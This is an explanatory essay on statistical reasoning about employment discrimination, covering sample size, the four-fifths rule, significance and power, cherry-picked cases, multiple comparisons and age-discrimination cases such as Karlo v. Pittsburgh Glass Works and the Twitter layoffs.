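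"A Model of Nonbelief in the Law of Large Numbers" describes a person who knows the true rate but believes that each sample may have its own rate, drawn from a range around the true one. Suppose this person thinks that a fair firm hires women half the time, but that the rate typically drifts by 10 points from sample to sample. They will expect the share of women to miss 50% by about 18 points among 10 hires and by 10 points among 1,000. The correct figures are 16 and 1.6 points. If a firm hires 400 women among 1,000 people, this person will see an ordinary fluctuation, even though the gap is more than six standard errors.

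People who think this way have little reason to look for large samples, so they rely on anecdotes and their own experience. One vivid story can also change their minds after they have read a survey of thousands of people. If they gave the survey its proper weight, the story would hardly change their view, even if they counted it a hundred times more than they should.

Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2017), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, tested both mistakes with people who earned money for accurate answers. They divided the possible results of 1,000 coin flips into five ranges of nearly equal probability. Participants gave the two outer ranges probabilities of 26% and 27%, but the true figure for each was 21.5%, so they overestimated how often large samples stray far from an even split. Answers about 10 flips depended heavily on the form of the question. In one experiment, the average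 probability given to exactly five heads was 20% when participants had 11 categories and 39% when they had two (the true figure is 25%). Allowing for this, the researchers judged that beliefs about the spread of results in 10 flips were fairly accurate. But participants still thought a run of heads made tails more likely, and gave only a 32% to 37% probability to another head after nine in a row.

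There is therefore stronger evidence that people undervalue large samples than that they overvalue small ones, at least when members of the general public judge coin tosses. Either mistake makes five friends' stories and a survey of 5,000 workers seem closer in reliability than they are.

### The four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, applies one threshold to samples of every size. Enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the EEOC, adopted in 1978.

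Suppose an employer hires 3 of 10 applicants from one group and 20 of 50 from another. The rates are 30% and 40%, so their ratio is 0.75, which is below the threshold. One more hire from the smaller group would make the rates equal.

A fair employer will often fail a test that flags any group hired at less than 80% of the other group's rate. Suppose the employer hires 40% of both groups in the long run, and in one sample hires 20 of 50 applicants from the larger group. If the smaller group has 10 applicants, it will get three jobs or fewer 38% of the time, and the test will flag it. It will get six or more 17% of the time, and the test will flag the larger group. The test will therefore flag one group or the other in 55% of cases.

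In large samples the same threshold can be too lenient. In the experiment on 108 large companies, 23.0% of applications with Black names and 25.1% of those with White names led to a contact. If a contact counted as selection, the ratio would be 0.92, well above the threshold, but a gap of that size in more than 80,000 applications is far larger than chance would produce.

Wainer describes a similar mistake from medieval England. From 1150, inspectors of the coinage weighed perhaps 100 coins together and allowed the batch the same percentage error as a single coin. But chance errors in a total grow with the square root of the number of coins, so a batch of 100 should have had 10 times the allowance of one coin instead of 100 times. The mint could make its coins too heavy or too light within that limit, and someone there could melt down the heavy ones.

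The guidelines allow for this problem. Under them, a smaller difference may count if it is significant in statistical and practical terms, and a larger one may not if it rests on small numbers. These qualifications are harder to remember than the 80% figure.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion, concludes that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and so push employers to make decisions by race. The opinion doesn't discuss the 80% threshold, but the concern about race-based decisions is more pressing when numbers are small, since an employer can raise the ratio of selection rates from 0.75 to 1 by choosing one person because of their group. The opinion does accept statistics as one piece of evidence of intentional discrimination.

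The National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out that the opinion did not change Title VII or end private lawsuits over disparate impact. The EEOC projected in its regulatory agenda that it would rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Whether or not the EEOC rescinds them, employers and courts will still have to decide how much a result like 3 out of 10 proves.

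### "Not significant" does not mean "no discrimination"

A significance test accounts for sample size by calculating how often a gap at least as large would arise if the employer treated both groups alike. If an employer hires 20 of 50 applicants from the larger group and the smaller group has only 10 applicants, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small numbers, finds a significant shortfall at the usual 5% level only if the employer hires none of the 10.

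A fair employer and one that hires the smaller group at half the rate it should might each hire 20 of 50 applicants from the larger group.

| Result for the smaller group | Chance if the true rate is 40% (fair) | Chance if the true rate is 20% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three or fewer of 10 hired (below four-fifths) | 38% | 88% | 2.3 |
| None of 10 hired (significant) | 0.6% | 11% | 18 |
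| At least one of 10 hired (not significant) | 99.4% | 89% | 0.9 |

The four-fifths rule flags most unfair employers, but also many fair ones. The significance test almost never flags a fair employer as discriminating against the smaller group, but it misses eight or nine of every ten unfair ones. The likelihood ratio of 0.9 in the last row means that a non-significant result is almost no evidence of fairness. With samples this small, an employer whose test "found no discrimination" has learned very little, and so has a rejected applicant who points to a ratio of 0.75.

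A margin of error shows this more clearly than a significance test. When 3 of 10 people are hired from one group and 20 of 50 from another, the smaller group's hiring rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41 percentage points lower to 21 points higher. That range includes both severe discrimination against the group and strong favouritism towards it. If the same rates held for ten years, with 30 of 100 hired from one group and 200 of 500 from the other, a gap at least that large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time.

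Tversky and Kahneman recommended that researchers calculate a study's power before running it. They cited a review of one volume of a psychology journal, in which the average power was 18% for small effects and 48% for medium ones. People who read "not significant" as "no difference" may clear an employer on the basis of a study that could easily have missed a real difference.

### Why significant results from small studies exaggerate

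A small study can mislead even when its result is statistically significant. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin showed in *Beyond Power Calculations* (2014) that such a result is likely to exaggerate the effect and may even get its direction wrong.

In the running example, the true callback rates are 10% and 6.5%, a gap of 3.5 percentage points. If a researcher sends 100 applications for each group, the standard error of the gap is 3.9 points, so the observed gap must be about 7.6 points to be statistically significant. Any significant result would therefore be more than twice the true gap, and could occur only if chance added to the real effect.

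The table shows the consequences for this gap and the smaller one that Kline and colleagues found. The figures are based on the normal approximation.

| True callback rates | Applications per group | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant gaps, as a multiple of the true gap | Share of significant gaps in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 6.5% | 100 | 15% | 2.7 | 1.4% |
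| 10% and 6.5% | 965 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |
| 25.1% and 23.0% | 100 | 6% | 6.8 | 16% |
| 25.1% and 23.0% | 1,000 | 20% | 2.3 | 0.6% |
| 25.1% and 23.0% | 6,500 | 80% | 1.1 | Almost none |

In the third row, the significant gaps that researchers find will average about 14 points, though the true gap is 2.1 points. About one in six researchers who find a significant gap will report that employers favour the group they actually disfavour.

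The exaggeration comes from selection. If everyone published every result, the small studies would average out to the true gap. But journals, campaigners and reporters prefer significant findings, so the studies people hear about are disproportionately those that overestimated the gap by chance. This can inflate a finding of bias against women as easily as one against men. Selection has little effect on the large résumé experiments, because their gaps are several times their standard errors.

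### Blind auditions

The most famous study of hiring in orchestras shows how hard it is to judge noisy evidence fairly. Orchestras, starting with the Boston Symphony, began auditioning candidates behind a screen, originally to stop conductors from choosing their own students or favourites (The Japan Times, 2019). The economists Claudia Goldin and Cecilia Rouse collected the records of 7,065 candidates in 588 audition rounds at eight orchestras to study whether the screens had helped women (*Orchestrating Impartiality*, 2000).

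Comparing women's success with and without a screen could mislead, because screens may have encouraged less experienced women to audition. Goldin and Rouse therefore compared the same musicians' results with and without a screen. This removed fixed differences in talent, but only musicians who had auditioned both ways contributed to the estimate. The researchers then had to divide them among preliminary, semifinal and final rounds, which left much smaller samples than the thousands they started with.

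Goldin and Rouse concluded that a screen at orchestra auditions raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, and raised her chance of winning the final severalfold. In the semifinals, women did worse behind a screen. Goldin and Rouse suggested that juries who could see the candidates may have made a point of sending women through to the final. Over the whole process, from first round to job, the estimated advantage for women in a completely blind audition was about 5 percentage points and not statistically significant, and it disappeared where there was a semifinal. The paper's abstract mentions the large standard errors and the result in the opposite direction.

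Writers repeated the 50% figure for years without these qualifications. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen objected that the paper's simple comparison of success rates favoured men in blind auditions, and its more elaborate estimates were too uncertain to support the headline claim. Reason's *A Famous Study Found That Blind Auditions Reduced Sexism in the Orchestra* called the findings "significantly overstated". In a passage quoted in Graph Paper Diaries' *From the Archives* (2019), Gelman agreed with much of Pallesen's criticism but thought it was not new, since the evidence "was all in plain sight" in the original paper.

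The 50% figure is one favourable result among several noisy ones, the kind of estimate Gelman and Carlin warn about, and the true effect in those rounds is probably smaller. The data are compatible with a useful benefit to women, with no benefit, and in some rounds with harm. Critics who say that the study has been debunked, and that screens therefore made no difference, treat a wide margin of error as an estimate of zero. The records end in the mid-1990s, so they can't show how much bias juries have today.

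### Moving small groups' rates towards the average

Investigators who have to judge many small units can do better than either taking each rate at face value or ignoring the small ones. Partial pooling estimates a unit's rate by moving its observed rate towards the average of similar units, and moves it further when the unit has fewer cases. The observed rate gets the weight

τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

and the average gets the rest. Here τ is the typical spread of true rates between units, σ² is the variance of a single case, which is p(1 − p) for a rate, and n is the number of cases. The formula compares how much units really differ with how much chance makes them appear to differ.

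Suppose the branches of a company hire 30% of female applicants on average, with a standard deviation τ of 5 points between branches, and one branch has hired 10%. If that branch had 20 female applicants, the sampling variance σ²/n is 0.21/20, or 0.0105, and the variance between branches τ² is 0.0025. The weight on the branch's own rate is 0.0025/0.013, or 0.19, so the estimate is 0.19 × 10% + 0.81 × 30%, or about 26%. If it had 500 female applicants, the weight is 0.86 and the estimate is about 13%. Chance therefore accounts for most of the branch's 20-point shortfall with 20 applicants, but only a small part of it with 500.

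Wainer calls one version of this old idea Kelley's equation, and thinks not knowing it is nearly as dangerous as not knowing the standard error. Economists use a related method, empirical Bayes, to estimate discrimination by individual employers.

Pooling data across branches can hide one that discriminates. If a branch manager refuses to hire women and rejects all 20 who apply, a formula that pools the branches can still estimate his branch's hiring rate for women at 24%. A woman he turned away could fairly complain that the statistician had used other branches' good behaviour to excuse his.

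The formula fails here because it assumes that true rates cluster in a bell curve around the average, which makes a rate near zero practically impossible. Kline and Walters's evidence that discrimination is slight in most jobs and heavy in a few suggests a different assumption. If 95% of branches hire women at a rate of 30% and the other 5% at a rate of 5%, twenty refusals in a row have a probability of 0.08% at an ordinary branch and 36% at a bad one, a likelihood ratio of about 450. Since only one branch in 20 is bad, the odds that this one is bad are 450 × 5/95, or about 24 to 1. Pooling with this assumption gives an estimated hiring rate of about 6% for this branch.

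With two hires out of 20, the same calculation gives only about a 26% chance that the branch is a bad one, enough to justify looking at its files but not to accuse anyone. The result depends on the assumed 5%, which an investigator has to estimate from the other branches, and on whether those branches are similar. If the whole company discriminates, moving every branch towards the company average will preserve the discrimination in all of them.

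### Groups too small to report

Statistical agencies often leave small groups out of published figures, which may be because the figures would be unreliable or because readers could identify individuals from them. Native Americans are a small share of most US samples, and they appear so often as an asterisk or a blank that the National Congress of American Indians has called them the "Asterisk Nation". The Bureau of Labor Statistics began to publish a monthly unemployment rate for American Indians and Alaska Natives only in 2022. The first figure was about 11%, compared with about 4% nationally.

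Leaving out an unreliable figure keeps it from misleading readers, but they may take the blank to mean there is no problem. Agencies can instead survey extra members of the group, print the figure with its margin of error, or combine five years of data, which cuts the standard error by more than half.

New York City's rules on automated hiring tools similarly let auditors leave small groups out of one calculation. Employers who screen candidates with such a tool must have an independent auditor compare selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor divides each category's rate by the highest category's rate, as in the four-fifths rule, although the city sets no passing mark. Auditors may leave out of this calculation any category that makes up less than 2% of the data.

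A category's percentage of applicants is the wrong test of whether its selection rate is reliable, because the standard error depends on the number of people in the category and hardly at all on their share of the total. If auditors may leave out categories with less than 2% of applicants, an audit of 100,000 applicants could omit a category of 1,900 people, although a selection rate of 30% would have a standard error of only 1 percentage point. An audit of 500 applicants would have to include a category of 15 people, whose rate would have a standard error of 12 points. Combining race and sex makes omission more likely. If Native Americans are 3% of applicants and half of them are women, the auditor may leave out both Native American women and Native American men, because each group is only 1.5% of applicants.

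The city's rule requires the published summary to include a reason for each omission, along with the omitted category's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can still work out the ratio and its standard error.

National data on small groups at work will soon be scarcer. In July the EEOC (2026) proposed to stop requiring employers to report the make-up of their workforces. In December the commission voted 2–1 to end the requirement, according to *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race and sex* (Hsu, 2026). The EEOC had collected these figures since 1966 and used them to look for signs of discrimination.

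The reports counted employees, not applicants, so they could not give hiring rates, and a single firm's report had all the problems of a small sample. They were useful for studying small groups because they could be combined across firms. One company may employ two Native American engineers, too few to support any conclusion, but thousands of companies together employ enough to compare with other engineers. Household surveys can partly replace the reports, but they cover only a sample of workers, few of whom will be Native American engineers.

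## Picking cases and subgroups to fit a conclusion

Cherry-picking means presenting the cases or figures that fit a conclusion and leaving out the rest. It can mislead even when every statement is true. For example, a website that collects verified accounts of women passed over for promotion can still mislead its readers if the same search would have turned up as many men. People who cherry-pick may intend to mislead, or they may have noticed only the cases they expected.

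### The Chinese robber fallacy

The writer Alyssa Vance coined the term "Chinese robber fallacy" for using "a generic problem to attack a specific person or group" when other groups have the problem at least as much. *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers*, a 2015 Slate Star Codex essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, made the term better known.

The fallacy starts with bad behaviour that occurs in every large group, such as robbery. The speaker collects true examples from one group only. A listener who objects that one example proves nothing is given fifty more, and starts to think that so many cases must mean something. But the number of cases depends on the size of the group as well as on how common the behaviour is. Alexander notes that if one in a thousand of more than a billion Chinese people is a robber, there are a million Chinese robbers to cite. Reciting one every ten seconds,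 twelve hours a day, would take nearly eight months (the essay says four), and the listener would still not know whether Chinese people rob more often than anyone else.

Alexander shows how persuasive selected cases are by opening with a list of cardiologists. Several performed unnecessary operations for money, others lost their jobs for sexual harassment, and one hired a hitman to kill a rival. He then admits that he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than other people. He chose the profession more or less at random, after a cardiologist shouted at him.

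Picking cases can make any group look like the perpetrators or the victims of discrimination. Suppose that each year employers openly refuse jobs to 1 in 100,000 members of a group of 40 million because of who they are. That makes 400 cases a year, enough for a news story every day. In another group of 200 million, the same rate would produce 2,000 cases, and a rate five times as high would produce 10,000. A reader who sees only the daily stories about the first group will get the same impression whichever rate applies to the second.

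Alexander uses the police as an example of a supposed victim group. In a 2015 poll, 58% of likely US voters agreed that there was a "war on police", though that year was on course to have fewer officers shot dead than any since 1887 except 2013. The same objection applies to stories of police brutality. Someone who hears one such story a week and guesses that another 50 go unreported for each would estimate about 2,650 incidents a year. That is one for every 38 officers if the country has 100,000 of them, or one for every 377 if it has a million. Few people with a strong opinion about how common police brutality is know which number of officers is closer to the truth.

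### Weighing how a case was chosen

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls facts that someone has selected before passing them on "filtered evidence". His remedy is to draw conclusions from the fact that someone chose to present the case, as well as from the case itself. In terms of the likelihood ratio, the question is how probable it is that a reader would see this evidence under each hypothesis:

P(reader sees these cases | firm is biased) / P(reader sees these cases | firm is fair)

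Suppose a large firm makes 40 promotions in which the weaker candidate gets the job. If the firm is fair, 20 of these favour men and 20 favour women. If it is biased against women, 36 favour men and 4 favour women. A campaigner who looks until she has found five women who lost out to weaker men will succeed at either firm, so the likelihood ratio for her list is about 1. If an auditor instead draws five of the 40 files at random, the probability that all five favour men is 2.4% at the fair firm and 57% at the biased one, a ratio of about 24. The auditor's five files would be stronger evidence of bias even if they were the same five the campaigner found.

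Readers often don't know whether a list of cases came from a search or a random draw. If a reader thinks the two are equally likely for the five files, the probabilities become 79% for the biased firm and 51% for the fair one. The ratio drops from 24 to 1.5, so even a moderate suspicion of selection removes most of the value of the evidence.

A failed search can be stronger evidence than a successful one. Suppose the campaigner's methods give her a 10% chance of finding each woman who lost out, and she finds none. That would happen 12% of the time at the fair firm and 2% of the time at the biased one, so it favors fairness by a likelihood ratio of about 5. Likewise, someone trying to show that the biased firm mistreats men could find at most four cases, because only four exist. When a determined advocate offers one doubtful example, it is reasonable to suspect that there was nothing better.

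### When a chosen list still counts

*Littlewood's Law and the Global Media*, an essay on how news selects the extraordinary, argues that readers may eventually have to ignore individual anecdotes. Ten stories of bad behaviour in a village of 100 people reveal something about the village, but ten stories from a world of billions reveal almost nothing, because one can find ten examples of nearly anything in a population that large. The essay proposes, half seriously, that writers give each anecdote and each study space in proportion to its sample size, so that a page about one person would require 100 pages about a study of 100.

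Ignoring every anecdote is a mistake, because some lists are good evidence however their compilers chose the entries. A list can disprove a claim that something never happens, and it can set a minimum for how often it happens. If someone documents 400 separate cases in one year in a group of 40 million, the yearly rate is at least 1 in 100,000, so an estimate of one in a million is too low. The list can't show how much higher the true rate is, if at all, or whether the rate is lower in other groups.

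An exhaustive search removes the problem of selection. If an investigator reads every promotion file at a firm and finds 36 mistakes that favour men and 4 that favour women, there are no unread files that could show the opposite. When an exhaustive search is impossible, it helps to search for cases involving both groups in the same way. An investigator who searches the same newspapers for the same years, using the same definition of a case, can compare the two totals, though they will still reflect what the newspapers chose to print.

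Whether the cases are separate also matters. In early 2017, dozens of Jewish institutions in the United States received bomb threats. *Littlewood's Law and the Global Media* attributes most of the threats to an Israeli Jew who may have had a brain tumour, and some others to an American journalist. The threats frightened people and looked like a wave of antisemitism inspired by Donald Trump's election, but their number was poor evidence of how many Americans were antisemitic.

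The essay says that a surprising number of hate crimes turn out to be hoaxes. Someone who collects only the hoaxes and concludes that most reports are false makes the same mistake as someone who collects only the genuine cases. Estimating the share of false reports would require following up a representative sample of all reports.

### Success stories as evidence of fairness

People who think discrimination is rare can cherry-pick too, usually by citing members of a group who have succeeded. Suppose a million men and a million women are equally able and ambitious, and 1 in 10,000 of the men reaches a top job. If discrimination halves the women's chances, 100 men and 50 women will reach the top. A magazine could then accurately profile a different successful woman every week for almost a year.

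If equal numbers of men and women set out, and 100 men and 50 women reach the top, women's chances are half as good as men's. Looking at the successful women alone would not reveal this. A hospital that cites its male head of nursing as proof that it treats men fairly also fails to compare men's chances with women's.

Success stories may encourage people to apply who otherwise wouldn't, and that may be a good reason to publish them, but they aren't evidence about promotion rates. Readers also remember stories longer than figures, so a year of profiles could easily influence them more than one report on those rates.

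### Testing many subgroups

People can choose figures as selectively as stories. In the experiment on 108 large US employers, men and women did about equally well on average, but a writer could show bias against men by quoting only the results for clothing shops, or against women by quoting only those for wholesalers of durable goods.

An analyst who tests enough groups will find a gap even where there is no discrimination. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Two sexes, five age bands and two kinds of job are enough to define 20 subgroups. If a report mentions only the one "significant" subgroup, readers cannot see this problem, which is known as multiple comparisons.

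The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, the level falls from 5% to 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5%, but it makes real gaps harder to detect. The last column of the table shows the chance of detecting a real gap that a single test would find 80% of the time.

| Number of independent tests | Chance of at least one false alarm without correction | Level each test must reach after correction | Chance of detecting the real gap after correction |
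|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| 4 | 19% | 1.25% | 62% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.25% | 41% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% | 25% |

A larger sample can restore the statistical power lost by correcting for multiple tests. Detecting the difference between callback rates of 10% and 6.5% takes about 965 applications per group with one test, and about 1,840 per group if that test is one of 20. When the sample can't grow, as with the people an employer has already laid off, it is better to run fewer tests by deciding in advance which comparison matters, or to look for the pattern in a different set of decisions from the one that suggested it.

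An employer can also use many tests to hide a gap. Suppose a firm is biased against women and has enough applicants that a single test would have an 80% chance of detecting the bias. If the firm instead tests each of 20 equally sized departments separately, each test has only about a 10% chance of finding the gap. The firm can then truthfully announce that about 18 of its 20 departments show no significant difference between men and women.

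### Workers over fifty at Pittsburgh Glass Works

In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC* (2017), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, had to decide whether a subgroup figure was evidence or cherry-picking. Pittsburgh Glass Works (PGW) made car glass and began cutting staff when the car industry slumped in 2008. On 31 March 2009 it dismissed about 100 salaried employees in more than 40 locations or divisions. The head of each unit chose whom to dismiss, with no training or written guidelines, and PGW kept no record of the reasons. Rudolph Karlo and several other dismissed employees, all over fifty, sued under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act (ADEA), the 1967 law that protects workers aged 40 and over.

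One of the workers' claims in *Karlo et al v. Pittsburgh Glass Works, LLC* (2015) was disparate impact, for which they needed statistics. Their expert, the management professor Michael Campion, compared the dismissal rates of workers above and below four age cutoffs. The opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania reports his results, which rest on 100 dismissals among 876 employees. With cutoffs of 45, 50 and 55, the gaps were between 2.15 and 2.46 standard deviations, and gaps that large would arise by chance 1% to 3% of the time. With a cutoff of 40, the gap was 1.51 standard deviations, which would arise by chance 13% of the time.

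Adding workers in their forties therefore made the gap too small to be significant, but didn't remove it. Workers under 40 were still dismissed at only 69% of the rate for those over 40. These numbers fit a firm where about three-quarters of the staff were 40 or over and about 12% of them were dismissed, compared with 8.5% of the rest. Such a firm would have only about 200 younger workers, so sampling error alone would make a moderate gap hard to confirm.

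In other cases the gap could disappear completely, as in this invented firm.

| Age | Employees | Dismissed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 40 to 49 | 300 | 15 | 5% |
| 50 and over | 300 | 45 | 15% |
| All aged 40 and over | 600 | 60 | 10% |

The firm dismisses 10% of workers under 40 and 10% of those 40 or older. But it dismisses 15% of those over 50 and 8% of everyone younger, a gap of more than three standard deviations. Combining groups can also be a form of cherry-picking, because if the law allowed only the comparison at 40, the firm could offset harsh treatment of its oldest workers by protecting those in their forties.

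PGW and its supporters replied that plaintiffs would choose whichever age produced a significant result, as politicians draw electoral districts to suit themselves. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, warned the court of unlimited "gerrymandered segmentation". The objection has some merit, because someone who can try every cut-off from 41 to 65 and report the most significant result has a chance of a false alarm several times higher than 5%.

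The Third Circuit accepted the subgroup claim, mainly because of the wording of the law. The ADEA forbids harming employees because of their age, and the Supreme Court had held in 1996 that a 56-year-old could complain of losing his job to someone younger who was also 40 or older. The Third Circuit reasoned that the age of 40 determines who can sue but doesn't define what counts as age discrimination. Requiring everyone 40 or older to be counted together would harm the oldest workers most, because the average would include more of the colleagues who were favoured over them.

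The court also relied on *Connecticut v. Teal*, a 1982 Supreme Court case about race. Connecticut used a written test for promotions that Black employees failed more often than White ones. It then promoted so many of the Black employees who passed that Black candidates did better overall. The Supreme Court ruled that the overall result didn't excuse the test. The law protects individuals, and those who had failed gained nothing from the success of others.

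The Third Circuit thought that if plaintiffs manipulated age groups, trial judges could deal with this when deciding whether to admit an expert's evidence. Judges can ask whether the result holds at other cut-offs and whether the expert had a reason for the groups independent of the data. Experts can also avoid cut-offs by using a statistical model that estimates how the risk of dismissal changes with each year of age, which requires only one test.

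The court also endorsed a rule the plaintiffs had proposed, that a group may have a lower age limit but no upper one. Nobody can therefore claim for workers aged 50 to 55 while leaving out older colleagues whom the employer treated well. The court noted that the comparison at 40 can also mislead in the opposite direction. If an employer harms only workers over 65, the total for everyone over 40 may show a gap, and a 42-year-old might seem to have a claim.

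### The missing correction

The trial judge had also rejected Campion's evidence because Campion made no correction for multiple comparisons. The judge called the analysis "data-snooping, plain and simple". The company's expert, the statistician James Rosenberger, said that Campion had tested five age groups, so each result should reach the 1% level, and none did. Campion answered that he had tested four, leaving out workers over 60 because only 14 of them had lost their jobs, too few for a useful test. He argued that corrections are for researchers who search through huge numbers of possibilities, whereas he had tested one idea, that the risk of dismissal rises with age, at a few regular intervals.

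The strongest of Campion's results had a probability of about 1.4%. It fails the 1% level required for five tests and narrowly fails the 1.25% level required for four. If the test at 40 is left out because it addresses the wrong question, three tests remain and the result passes the required level of 1.67%. Whether the result passes therefore depends on how many tests to count, which can't be decided statistically.

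The Bonferroni correction was also a poor fit. Schachtman Law, a legal blog that criticizes the Third Circuit as too lenient, points out that the age groups were nested. Everyone over 55 is also over 50 and over 45, so the results tend to rise and fall together. The chance of at least one false alarm in four such tests is between 5% and 19%, and a correction designed for the worst case is usually too strict. But the overlap also weakens Campion's comparison of his significant results to repeated experiments on different samples, because the same dismissed workers over 55 contributed to all three results.

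A single test of age as a continuous scale would have avoided both problems. Campion said that he had added an analysis with only one test, but neither court described it, and the blogger asks why he hadn't begun with one. He also varied whom he counted, analysing six versions of the data. Some added an earlier round of dismissals or people listed in the records as retired, and the trial judge rejected those versions as speculation.

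The Third Circuit held that the trial judge had been too strict, because a missing correction may weaken an expert's evidence without making it inadmissible. It said the judge should have considered whether Campion still had good grounds for his opinion. Schachtman Law objects that whether to correct is a question of method, which judges are supposed to examine before a jury hears the evidence.

No court answered the remaining questions, including whether the dismissals had a disparate impact on workers over fifty. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works LLC*, the parties settled privately and the case closed in May 2017. A jury had awarded one plaintiff $922,060 the year before, but on a separate claim of retaliation after he complained.

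### Other courts and the Twitter layoffs

Three other federal appeal courts, the Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits, had rejected subgroup claims of disparate impact under the ADEA. McAllister (2019) calls this "the restrictive view". The Eighth Circuit worried that an employer would have to equalize dismissal rates across an almost infinite number of age groups, and might have to consider age to do so. The Third Circuit replied that a gap alone does not make an employer liable. Plaintiffs must identify the practice that caused it, and the employer can still win by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

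That defence succeeded in the next major case. In 2018 the Seventh Circuit agreed with the Third about subgroups but ruled for the employer, according to Justia's *O'Brien v. Caterpillar Inc* (2018). Caterpillar had shared out $7.8 million from a discontinued benefit fund, and employees old enough to retire got a share only if they retired. The plan had a disparate impact on older workers, but the court accepted that saving money and keeping peace with the union were reasonable grounds. AARP, the organization for older Americans, expected the disagreement between the circuits to reach the Supreme Court in its 2024 review, *Employment Discrimination*.

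A lawsuit over the mass layoffs at Twitter after Elon Musk bought it in 2022 shows how much the choice of cut-off can matter. *Zeman v. Twitter, Inc.*, a 2023 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California that followed the Third Circuit, gives the figures the plaintiff alleged for the main day of layoffs.

| Cut-off | Older workers laid off | Younger workers laid off | Gap in standard deviations |
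|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 149 of 248 (60%) | 2,537 of 4,716 (54%) | 1.94 |
| 60 | 24 of 33 (73%) | 2,662 of 4,931 (54%) | 2.15 |

(The ruling prints the last total as 4,913, but 4,931 agrees with the size of the workforce and with the reported gap.)

The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard deviations, so a lawyer for the workers would prefer to quote the second row, and a lawyer for Twitter would prefer the first. But neither row is much stronger than the other, because the gap in the second would be 1.8 standard deviations if one of the 24 workers over 60 had kept their job. The case still went forward, and The Washington Times (2024) reported that in September 2024 the judge let the former employees sue as a class.

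Federal agencies are now less likely to bring such cases because President Trump ordered them in April 2025 to move away from disparate impact, but workers can still sue. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes a claim that software from the company Workday screened out older applicants. A judge has allowed the plaintiff in that case to represent applicants aged 40 and over.

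### Questions to ask about a list or a figure

Asking four questions reveals most cherry-picking of either stories or statistics. Readers can try them on the list of cardiologists and the figure for Twitter workers over 60.

| Question | The cardiologists | Twitter workers over 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose it? | A writer who wanted to make a group look bad | The plaintiff, who was 63 when he lost his job |
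| From how many? | All the cardiologists who had ever been in the news | At least two possible cut-offs |
| Compared with what? | Nothing | Everyone under 60, including those in their fifties |
| Was it fixed in advance? | No, he collected cases to fit the conclusion | Unclear, but the lawsuit covers workers aged 50 and over, which points to the other cut-off |

A suspicious answer doesn't make the evidence false. Plaintiffs nearly always choose their own figures, and some of those plaintiffs are right. Fixing a comparison in advance isn't enough to make it a good one, either. Congress set the age threshold at 40 long before PGW dismissed anyone, but comparing workers above and below that age was still a poor test of how the company treated people over 50.

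When a source doesn't explain how it chose its cases, a reader can search for cases that point the other way. Someone who has read ten accounts of employers rejecting women because of their sex can spend the same time looking for accounts of employers rejecting men because of theirs. If these are equally easy to find, the first ten were weak evidence that women fare worse. If they are much harder to find, that is some evidence that women do fare worse, although it may only show which cases newspapers prefer to report.

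## What group figures say about a single case

People also reason from a group's rate to what happened to one member. In the running example, callback rates are 10% for favoured names and 6.5% for disfavoured ones. If a woman with a disfavoured name is rejected, how likely is it that she would have got a callback with a favoured one?

Of every 100 applicants with disfavoured names, employers reject 93.5. They would have rejected 90 of those applicants even if the names had been favoured ones. The name therefore accounts for 3.5 of the 93.5 rejections, or 3.7%. If a rejected applicant knows nothing else about her case, there is about a 96% chance that she would have been rejected anyway.

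This calculation assumes that no employer favours her group. If some do, the gap understates how many applicants lose a callback because of their names. Suppose that 5 in 100 disfavoured applicants lose a callback for this reason and 1.5 gain one. The gap is still 3.5 points, but 5 of the 93.5 rejections, or 5.3%, are due to the name. Without any assumption about employers, the share could be at most 10.7%, because only 10 in 100 applicants would have received a callback with a favoured name.

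Any one rejection probably had another cause, but discrimination still reduces the group's callbacks by about a third. It is therefore a mistake for an employer to cite the 3.7% to dismiss the group's complaint, or for an applicant to cite the lost callbacks to explain her own rejection.

### When the individual inference is strong

The figure of 3.7% is small because employers reject nearly everyone. If the favoured group succeeds at a rate f and the disfavoured group at a rate d, the share of the disfavoured group's rejections that the trait explains is

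(f − d) / (1 − d)

| Success rate, favoured group | Success rate, disfavoured group | Share of the disfavoured group's rejections due to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.7% |
| 25.1% (108 large firms, White names) | 23.0% (Black names) | 2.7% |
| 60% | 39% | 34% |
| 90% | 58.5% | 76% |

In every row but the second, the disfavoured group's success rate is 35% lower than the favoured group's. But someone refused a permanent contract that 90% of favoured colleagues receive has a much stronger claim than someone who gets no reply after answering an advertisement. The trait accounts for more than half of the disfavoured group's rejections whenever that group fails more than twice as often as the favoured one.

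An applicant's own qualifications therefore matter. If applicants from the favoured group with résumés as strong as hers get callbacks 60% of the time, the third row may describe her better than the first. This is the reference class problem again, and choosing a narrower class here can multiply the answer by nine.

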